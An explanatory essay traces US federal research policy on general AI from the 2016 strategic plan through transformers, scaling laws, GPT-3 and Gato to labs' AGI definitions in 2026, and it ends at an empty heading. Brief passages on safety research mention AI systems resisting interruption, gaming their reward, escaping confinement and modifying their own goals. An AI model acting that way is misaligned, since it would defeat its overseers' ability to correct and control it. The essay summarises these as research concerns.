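# Research on general-purpose AI, from the 2016 US strategic plan to 2026

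## What the 2016 plan said about general AI, and what experts then believed

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a single system that can learn, reason, plan and use language across many kinds of task with the flexibility of human intelligence. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising speech or playing a board game. Nearly all the AI that researchers had produced by 2016 was narrow. In October of that year the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), a strategy for federally funded research that included general AI among its long-term research areas. Its one paragraph on the subject put general AI decades in the future.

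The council coordinates science policy across the agencies of the US executive branch. In June 2016 its subcommittee on machine learning and AI ordered a national research plan, and a task force of agency officials produced one in about four months. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA, co-chaired the task force. Its members included officials from DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), NASA, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. The plan was written largely for the agencies they worked for. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, and the task force wanted that spending to follow common objectives, though each agency still chose its own programmes within its mission and budget.

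Strategy 1 of the plan's seven strategies concerns long-term investment in AI research and covers nine topics. The fourth is "Pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence", which comes between the theoretical limits of AI and the coordination of groups of AI systems. The plan uses "general-purpose" to mean "general", and federal documents did not give the term a second meaning until 2023.

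### The paragraph, claim by claim

The task force classified the two most famous AI systems of the day, Watson and AlphaGo, as narrow AI. IBM's Watson had beaten two of the best human players of the quiz game Jeopardy! in 2011, and AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Se-dol in March 2016. Both had been called "superhuman", but each could do only the task for which its engineers had designed it, and using either on a wider range of problems would take "a significant re-engineering effort". By this reasoning, a system is narrow to the extent that people have to rebuild it before it can do something new.

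The 2016 plan said general AI would show "the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence" in a broad range of cognitive domains. It listed six: learning, language, perception, reasoning, creativity and planning. It set no level of performance in any of them and proposed no test. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a National Science and Technology Council policy report released alongside the plan, used a stricter definition, requiring general AI to behave in a way "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". A system could plausibly meet the plan's description but not the report's if it were flexible in all six domains but still worse than people at some cognitive tasks. Whether general AI has arrived can therefore depend on which definition is used.

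One sentence of the plan describes how such a system would work. Broad learning capabilities would let it transfer knowledge from one domain to another and learn interactively, from experience and from people. Researchers call the first ability transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to help it perform or learn another. AlphaGo lacked this ability, so its skill at Go did not help it play chess.

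The task force wrote that there was "no general consensus" on when general AI would arrive, but that most AI researchers believed it was decades away and would take a long, sustained research effort to reach. It was unclear whether work on narrow AI would help, though lessons from either kind of AI might improve the other.

The 2016 plan's paragraph on general AI calls for research but sets out no programme, budget, milestones or research questions. The task force left budgets to the agencies throughout, so the missing budget means little, but the lack of research questions is harder to excuse because neighbouring passages include them. Those passages ask, for instance, for research into which classes of problem AI algorithms can solve in principle, and how a team of AI systems can plan without a single point of failure. The closest thing to a general AI programme is in another chapter, which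 describes DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns, the project behind Apple's Siri. The project began from the observation that everyday information systems lack the general and flexible abilities of human thought. The task force presented it as a success in human–AI collaboration.

### Why public money, and by what route

The task force had instructions to focus on areas that industry was unlikely to fund. It relied on the standard public-goods argument that firms do too little basic research because each bears the whole cost of its own work while everyone, including competitors, shares the benefit. The council's companion report cited economic literature estimating that research spending in general is a quarter to a half of the level that would be best for growth. Long delays make the problem worse because few investors will wait decades for a return. The task force gave the examples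 of the World Wide Web and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), whose foundations it dated to the 1960s and whose practical benefits came more than thirty years later.

For general AI, this argument depends on the forecast. If general AI is decades away, no company can expect a return in reasonable time, so the government has to pay. But companies may fund it themselves if they believe it is nearer or want it badly enough. The task force did not consider that possibility, although one of its two examples of narrow AI came from DeepMind, which was founded in 2010 to build general AI and had been owned by Google since 2014.

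The other assumption was technical. The task force described the history of AI as a series of waves. In the first, engineers wrote down experts' knowledge as if-then rules. In the second, from the 2000s on, machine learning took over and systems derived their rules from data. A "possible third wave", then just beginning, would focus on "explanatory and general AI technologies". The task force expected a system to build an explanatory model of some class of real-world phenomena, which could let it learn quickly, whereas image recognition in 2016 still depended on people labelling thousands of examples. The model might also supply something like "meaning" or "understanding", and the system could then cope with situations it had never met. The task force hedged almost every step with "could", "may" or "might".

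The council wrote in the companion report that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had "made little headway over many decades of research". It explained in a footnote that narrow AI was a collection of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could generalise from one solution. This is hard to reconcile with the council's description of machine learning, a couple of pages later, as a general approach to finding solutions for many different problems, given data about them. By that description, the method was already general in 2016, and only the trained systems were narrow. Foundation models, which learn from broad data mostly without human labels, later built on the method's generality.

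The third wave was one of many reasonable guesses, and researchers had no agreed alternative. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience with 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40% and large datasets 36%. A third of respondents chose methods that were "currently completely unknown".

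### Three kinds of milestone

The White House asked researchers at its 2016 workshops how the government could recognise that general AI was approaching. The companion report sorts their answers into three types.

Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until a single system could handle many loosely structured tasks. Their sample milestone was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housework. For others, the sign of progress would be a single method for applications that had previously needed separate methods. The remaining answers named specific technical challenges, above all transfer learning. The council gave the example of a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish, and might use that knowledge to learn much more quickly how to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

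These milestones are weak measures because none has a threshold. They also conflict, since the researchers who named transfer learning denied that the path lay in broadening or unification. And a housecleaning robot tests motors and grippers as much as intelligence, so a government that watched for one could miss a lot of progress in software. Still, the milestones came with a procedure for tracking them, which the plan lacked. The council recommended that its AI subcommittee track them and report to senior officials, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that industry warn the government when one was likely to be reached soon. It also foresaw that competition might drive commercial labs towards secrecy, which was the main obstacle to this tracking.

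### Did the experts say "at least decades"?

The two documents also differ on the forecast. The task force saw no general consensus, but the companion report says "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community", with which the council's technology committee concurred, is that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The cover letter, signed by the president's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith, calls it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by about 2036. But the footnote to the consensus sentence says expert opinion ranges from 2030, then 14 years away, to centuries away.

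The one survey of dates that the council cited was Müller and Bostrom's. Its authors avoided the term general AI and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it. These are the median answers:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
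|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The council reported the 2040 median, which was 24 years away in 2016 and fits "decades" as a central estimate. But it left out the 10% date, which matters because "at least decades" is a claim about the earliest plausible date. The typical respondent saw a 10% chance by 2022, only six years after the report. A straight line between the 10% and 50% medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2036 for the whole sample, and just under 30% for the most-cited authors. This interpolation is crude, but no reasonable curve fitted to those answers would support "very unlikely".

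The council had some grounds for being more cautious than the survey. The survey's bar was machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person, which is lower than matching people across all cognitive tasks. AGI enthusiasts supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and only a tenth of the Greek association answered. The medians also don't show the long tail of late dates (the mean for the 50% chance was 2081), and they exclude people who ticked "never" (4% at the 50% level, 17% at the 90% level). Above all, such forecasts have a bad record. The council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years, and Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. But a poor record is a reason for wide error bars in both directions, so it doesn't support a firm minimum.

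The council's phrase "at least decades" seems closer to the results of an older poll than to those of the later survey the council had. In 2006, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. The two polls cannot show how much opinion had changed, because the 2006 question described a harder goal and the audience was different.

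### How marginal was general AI?

Few researchers worked on general AI in 2016, though believing in it was fairly common. The ambition is as old as the field. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and it called for machines that would form concepts and "improve themselves". Promises of human-level AI within a few decades followed, and failed. According to the council, progress picked up only in the late 1990s, as researchers concentrated on sub-problems such as image recognition and medical diagnosis. That history gave researchers good reason to avoid the general problem.

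According to Müller and Bostrom, by the early 2010s general AI was "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research, and a "small minority" wanted to pursue it directly. This minority had adopted the label AGI, and its two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012 drew 111 people. The group was also beginning to attract money. OpenAI followed DeepMind, starting as a nonprofit lab in December 2015, and both hired leading machine-learning researchers.

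Mainstream experts were skeptical of general-purpose AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, came out a month before the White House documents, and the task force cited it repeatedly. The report found no sign of a "general purpose" AI in any approach it considered, and described each application as requiring years of focused research and its own careful construction. Its 17-member panel saw no imminent threat to humankind and expected none in the near future from machines with long-term goals of their own. The panel also called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible, a claim that went beyond its evidence.

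The White House received similar views when it asked for public comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the risks of general AI, published excerpts from the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main US scientific society for the field, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across cognitive tasks. It complained that the successes of Watson and AlphaGo had misled people into thinking that AI systems had general, transferable intelligence. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group wrote that superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were decades away and might never come.

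Most of these statements are about the AI systems of 2016 or about superintelligence. A researcher could accept nearly all of them and still give even odds that machines could do most human jobs by 2050, as the typical respondent among the survey's most-cited authors did. Few researchers, however, chose to work on building general AI.

### Superintelligence and current policy

The council devoted about a page of the companion report to the fear that machines might design better machines, which would design better ones still, until humans lost control. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies in the near to medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities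 and how to manage them. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired* at the time. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks of general intelligence over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are".

That reasoning fails if a useful precaution is worth taking early in one case but wasteful in the other. Bill Hibbard proposed such a precaution in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, because brains are physical and technology will eventually produce better ones. He concluded that the public had a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, and that governments should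 search for powerful systems as they search for weapons of mass destruction. Few people would want that for a technology on the scale of the smartphone. However, Hibbard gave no date for machines that outperform people at every job, so his argument concerns the size of the change and does not dispute the "decades" forecast.

By contrast, the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, thought the council was wise to set general AI aside. He wrote that progress on it had been disappointing, with no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future, and he called the celebrated narrow systems "idiot savants". But he complained that he found nothing in the report about explaining to the public how narrow AI differs from general intelligence. Before AI, he argued, every intelligent creature people had met had general intelligence,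 so they naturally assume that a world-class Go player could at least cope with driving a car. His complaint is a little unfair, because a footnote warns against this inference, but none of the report's 23 recommendations addresses it.

MIRI called the report "very promising", mainly for its support of research on longer-term capabilities. Its own submission had asked for an early start. Andrew Critch, a researcher there, argued that machine learning had advanced by trial and error, and that this would be the wrong way to approach superintelligent machines. He said a theory had to exist before the machines did, and that work on it should begin immediately.

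### The safety paragraph in Strategy 4

The task force did ask for some of that theory. Eleven pages after the general-AI paragraph, at the end of the strategy on safety and security, the 2016 plan has two sentences under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". They begin from the possibility that AI systems "may eventually" become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which the software itself, and no longer a human programmer, makes substantial changes to the software. To keep such systems safe the task force requested four lines of research:

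- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
- confinement strategies, which prevent the release of a system while people are evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers the values, goals or intentions of its users;
- value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification, so that a system that rewrites its own code cannot rewrite what it is trying to achieve.

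The plan set out a more concrete research agenda for self-improving software than for general AI, even though self-improving software was the more speculative prospect. The two passages do not refer to each other, and the task force did not estimate when self-improving software might appear.

The list also looks different from what some safety researchers were asking for at the time. In a comment that MIRI excerpted, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford named four topics it considered ready for funding: value learning, overseeing learning systems when human feedback is sparse, making sure that a system does not resist interruption, and preventing it from gaming its reward by taking the objective too literally. Researchers could study all four on existing learning algorithms. By contrast, three of the four items on the task force's list concern controlling a system that might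 change itself or escape, and in 2016 nobody had such a system to experiment on.

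## 2017 to 2023: one method comes to cover many tasks

The 2016 plan set out no programme for general AI, and DARPA came closest to creating one. In September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion across new and existing programmes. The agency divided the history of AI into three waves, much as the 2016 plan had, and wanted to build the third, "contextual adaptation". It said that second-wave machine learning systems depended on large amounts of high-quality training data, did not adapt to changing conditions, came with few performance guarantees and could not explain their results. The agency's director, Steven Walker, added that training had to "cover every eventuality", which he called costly and ultimately impossible.

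Only some of this money went to work on general abilities. DARPA's summary page, *AI Next*, gives a total of about 50 programmes, and the first area it lists is automating Pentagon business such as security-clearance vetting. Inside Defense reported that DARPA wanted to spend the $2 billion over five years and had requested $409 million for AI research in fiscal year 2020. Individual programmes were small. The figures below, in millions of dollars by fiscal year, come from DARPA's budget documents *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) and *Information & Communications Technology* (2019).

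| Programme | Aim | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong Learning Machines | Learn new tasks in use without forgetting old ones | 19.0 | under another budget line | under another budget line |
| Explainable AI | Give users reasons for a system's conclusions | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Machine Common Sense | Reason about everyday situations | – | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Learning with Less Labels | Cut the labelled data that training needs | – | 6.3 | 14.5 |
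| Accelerating AI | Automate vetting and software accreditation, among other things | – | – | 24.1 |

### Lifelong learning and common sense

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme addressed catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned from an old one. In *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), the programme's manager, Hava Siegelmann, asked for "paradigm-changing approaches" and ruled out incremental improvements to neural networks. Several teams drew on biology. One at the University of California, Irvine planned to study how the hippocampus and the cortex share the work of memory, and one at Tufts University was examining regeneration in salamanders.

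Five groups built systems, each for a different simulated setting: searching a building, flying a drone, driving a car, exploring an open world and playing the strategy game StarCraft. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how evaluators compared them. Each system faced a sequence of tasks without being told how many there would be or whether any would recur. The evaluators measured whether it kept learning, whether it carried skills from one task to another, and whether it could continue indefinitely with limited memory and time. They found several trade-offs, and the best known is that systems that retain old skills well are slower to learn new ones. The scoring method works in any domain and may be the most reusable thing the programme produced. DARPA wanted a wide array of settings and each team built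 a system for its own, so the programme ended with five specialised learners.

Machine Common Sense came closer to the goal of general AI. DARPA funded it hoping to make progress towards AGI, according to the developmental psychologist David Moore in the abstract of a talk (USC Information Sciences Institute, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*). In its call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense*, the agency asked for systems that could understand new situations and transfer learning to new domains. It pursued two strategies, described on its *Machine Common Sense* programme page. Under one, a system would learn from experience as a child does and form models of objects, agents and places. Under the other, a system would read the Web "like a research librarian" and fill a repository of commonsense knowledge that could answer questions.

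The child strategy led to a set of controlled tests, which the evaluation team based on methods psychologists have used with infants since the 1960s. The strategy also helped with robots. DARPA (2022) reported that they performed better after training entirely in simulation. The programme aimed for competence like that of infants and toddlers, well short of an adult's common sense, but according to Moore's abstract it still exposed weaknesses in current AI.

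Under the librarian strategy, DARPA expected researchers to extract commonsense facts from the Web and store them where other systems could look them up. Learning from the Web turned out to work, but the language models described below did it differently. Nobody specified what they should extract from Web text, and whatever they learned stayed inside the network.

Few experts expected one method to cover many tasks. *AI RFI Responses* (2018), published by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, includes an October 2018 comment in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that supervised learning from text and hand-coded knowledge bases had both so far failed to provide common sense. The association added that neither existing funding programmes nor industry research was likely to overcome the difficulties of understanding intelligent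 behaviour.

### The 2019 update

In June 2019 the National Science and Technology Council issued an update of the plan. The update kept the 2016 text and added boxes of new comment above it, so the paragraph on general AI, including its forecast, was unchanged. Nearly 50 individuals and organisations had responded to a request for comments, and none asked the council to drop any of the seven strategies.

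In the new comment on long-term research, the council described recent progress as mostly statistical learning on specialised, well-defined tasks. It wanted more work on machine learning, but it also called for "parallel sustained efforts" to reach general-purpose AI, and for research in other areas such as commonsense reasoning, knowledge representation and planning. This was reasonable when nobody knew which methods would lead to general-purpose AI. The council cited a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which had found that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months, but used it only to support investment in data, hardware and security. It drew no conclusion about general AI. Four months before the update came out, OpenAI had announced a model that learned a range of tasks through machine learning alone.

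### How a transformer predicts the next word

The design behind that model came from Google. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, a neural network they built for translation. A language model uses a transformer to predict the next word of a text, in these steps:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) that also records its position.
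2. For every token, the network calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. This step is called attention. In "Maria dropped the glass because she was tired", it lets the vector for "she" take in information from "Maria".
3. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately.
4. The transformer repeats the last two steps in layer after layer, so that later layers can work on what earlier ones have combined.
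5. The network converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

To apply attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The weight of token j in token i's output depends on the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each key. The network rescales these weights to add up to one, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values.

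In training, software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable. Researchers had mostly used recurrent networks for text, which process it one word at a time. A transformer processes every position in a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips and makes very large training runs practical.

Predicting what comes next in a text requires no human labels, because the text contains the answers. It also draws on many skills. To predict what follows "37 + 48 =", a model has to add. To predict what follows "the capital of Kenya is", it needs some geography, and an English sentence followed by "in French:" calls for a translation. Common phrases and grammar are enough for many predictions, but once a model has learned those, many of its remaining errors are ones that such skills would help it avoid. Training works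 to reduce all of these errors together, so a large enough model with enough text learns skills that nobody set it as separate tasks.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI tested this idea in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from about 8 million web pages. They tested it on tasks without further training. On questions about a passage of text, it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. Other results were poor. When the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 wrote a summary, but by the usual measure its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random. It correctly answered only 4.1% of one set of factual questions.

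Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, repeated the experiment with a model more than 100 times larger in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers gave it each task in up to three ways: with only a description, with one worked example, or with as many examples as would fit in the input, usually between 10 and 100, which they called few-shot learning. The parameters didn't change during the tests, because the examples were part of the text the model was given to continue. A user could therefore set a new task by writing a few lines, without the re-engineering that Watson or AlphaGo would have needed.

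Given examples in its input, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, more than systems that engineers had tuned for the test and that, like GPT-3, could not consult documents. It added two-digit numbers without error, three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, and five-digit numbers correctly only about 10% of the time. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On a standard collection of language tasks, it scored 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best tuned system.

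### What the scaling laws predict

OpenAI's researchers had grounds for expecting a larger model to do better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss. To calculate the loss, they took the probability p that a model had given to each token that really came next, and averaged −ln p over a large amount of text. A perfect predictor would score zero. As long as data was plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters N by a simple formula, or scaling law:

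L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives a loss of 88,000^0.076, or about 2.38. With 10 billion parameters, it gives 8,800^0.076, or about 1.99. The ratio of the second loss to the first is 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by about 16% from any starting point. In this example, the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from about 9% to about 14%. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, but the improvement is predictable, so a lab could use cheap training runs to forecast the result of a costly one.

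The formula for N assumes that the model does not run short of text. Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most of any extra computation on size. With ten times the computation, they would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens of training text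 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty, so by this standard it was far too large for its data.

A lower loss does not by itself show general ability. The loss is an average over text similar to the training data. Most tokens in that text depend on grammar, style and topic, so a skill that matters in one sentence in a million hardly affects the average. Individual skills also do not improve as smoothly as the loss. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time, and even the full model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings. The loss also does not measure abilities that the test text does not exercise, such as controlling a robot. Researchers therefore have to test for general ability directly, on many different tasks.

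### Two of the 2016 milestones

By 2022 researchers had largely reached one of the 2016 milestones, a single method for many applications. They had previously built separate systems for translation, summarisation and question answering, but could apply GPT-3 to all three with one set of parameters. Other groups applied transformers to images and used attention to predict the shapes of proteins.

DeepMind went furthest in training one model for many tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. Gato played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score. All its data, including button presses and joint movements, was converted into tokens, and the model learned to predict the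 next one. However, Gato learned control largely by imitating recordings of specialist agents, which had already learned to play each game in separate training runs. It therefore showed that one network could hold many skills, but gave much less evidence about whether it could acquire them alone.

The evidence on transfer learning, another of the milestones, is more mixed. The council's example involved translation between new pairs of languages, and Google came close to it within weeks of the report. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that was trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and could then translate Portuguese into Spanish without having seen an example. GPT-3's training text was about 93% English, yet with a few examples it translated French, German and Romanian into English better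 than earlier systems that had learned without paired translations. It did worse when translating from English into those languages.

Brown and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether GPT-3, in few-shot learning, learned a new task from the examples or recognised one it had met in training. Only learning a new task would be transfer in the council's sense. Gato gave a clearer test because its designers left some tasks out of its training. Training on other tasks helped it learn some of these faster, but did not help with an Atari boxing game, whose images looked unlike the rest of its data. By 2022, researchers had shown transfer between languages and between related tasks, but little between domains with nothing obvious in common.

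### The second wave, scaled up

This success came almost entirely from the kind of learning that the 2016 plan had assigned to the second wave. GPT-3 is a statistical model of text, and its designers gave it no explanatory model. They made the network and the data much larger. The task force had treated the need for hand-labelled examples as a limit that a third wave might overcome, but second-wave systems overcame it by learning to predict text, which requires no labels.

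An experiment by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) complicates this verdict. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and editing that activity changed the moves the model predicted. So training on prediction alone can produce an internal model of what the data describes, at least for a small closed game. In 2023, researchers still disagreed about how far large language models had done the same for the wider world.

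GPT-3 still had several of the faults that DARPA had complained about in 2018. It needed even more data than the systems DARPA had criticised, came with no guarantees, and worked in ways that nobody could explain in detail. Walker was wrong, though, that training had to cover every eventuality, since a few examples in the input were often enough for GPT-3 to do a new task. The problem behind Lifelong Learning Machines also remained, because GPT-3's parameters stayed fixed after training and it lost anything it had picked up from a user's examples when the next text began.

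Public money paid for much of the groundwork. The US Office of Naval Research supported the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. Canadian public agencies supported the University of Montreal group that introduced attention for translation in 2014. This fits the task force's argument about long delays between research and reward. But the transformer, the GPT models, the scaling laws and Gato came from company labs, where the main expense was computation. In July 2019, a month after the council repeated that general AI was decades away, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI to help build it.

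### The 2023 update

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* came out in May 2023, two months after OpenAI's GPT-4. This time the council rewrote the passage on general AI and combined it with another, "Developing scalable AI systems", under the heading "Pursuing Research on Scalable General-Purpose AI Systems". In earlier versions, "scalable" had referred to teams of AI systems that plan and act together. The merged passage left out that subject, along with the contrast between narrow and general AI, the list of six cognitive domains and the forecast that general AI was decades away.

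The council instead described foundation models as "a development toward scalable general-purpose AI". It gave GPT-4 and BERT, a Google language model from 2018, as examples of systems whose skills "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". General-purpose AI was still a goal, but the term now also covered early versions that companies were already selling.

The research request changed with it. The council asked for work to reduce fabrications and harmful biases, to make large models more valid, reliable and secure, to explain their outputs, to protect privacy and to design safeguards. Nothing in the passage is about making the models more general, probably because companies were already doing that. Elsewhere in the update, the council noted that AI researchers were leaving universities for industry, and that those without access to data and computation "will simply not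 be competitive". Like the council's request, most of the 60 or so responses to the White House's early 2022 call for public comments dealt with ethics, safety or security.

In a paragraph on long-term risks in Strategy 4, which covers safety and security, the council listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or by other means. It also listed the entanglement of AI in every part of daily life, and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the intended task. The paragraph is blunter than the 2016 plan, which had not connected general AI with self-improving software, but it sets out less of a research agenda. The council wrote that the risks were hard to quantify and needed more study, but it dropped the four lines of safety research that the 2016 plan had requested.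 The nearest replacement is in the passage on security, which mentions the need for metrics of "goal alignment".

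## 2023 to 2026: general AI becomes the stated aim of the leading labs

By the time the council dropped its forecast, companies training the most capable models had made general AI their stated aim. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The 2016 plan lists cognitive abilities, whereas the Charter requires systems to work autonomously and do most paid work better than people. A model that answered every question brilliantly but needed a person to direct each step would not qualify, but a collection of specialised systems that together did most jobs might.

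### What the labs mean by the term

Two of OpenAI's commitments depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it instead. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI had also agreed with Microsoft that Microsoft's rights to its technology would change once OpenAI reached AGI. Press reports in December 2024 said the two companies had agreed to count AGI as reached only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this a stark departure from the Charter.

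In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Their joint statement of February 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), left the definition of AGI unchanged. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

OpenAI's chief executive had restated the company's aims the day before in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He kept the mission sentence about AGI and added the goal of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He did not repeat the promise to stop competing, and wrote only that OpenAI expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts". Desmarais (2026) concluded in Euronews that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI. That conclusion fits the document's emphasis, but the mission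 had not changed.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated general AI as a matter of degree, ranking systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. They classed AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow AI. As the writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, the scheme compares systems with people skilled at a task and counts only non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation. Even in a 2025 update, the researchers put current systems at "emerging AGI", one step below competent. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

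Other executives avoid the term. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he has "always disliked" it, and its president, Daniela Amodei, as calling it "outdated". Dario Amodei prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so he objects to the word more than to the ambition. In July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made "personal superintelligence" for everyone his company's aim. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did not expect AGI as the contract defined it any time soon, and he dismissed self-declared achievements as "benchmark hacking".

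### "Welcome to the AGI era"

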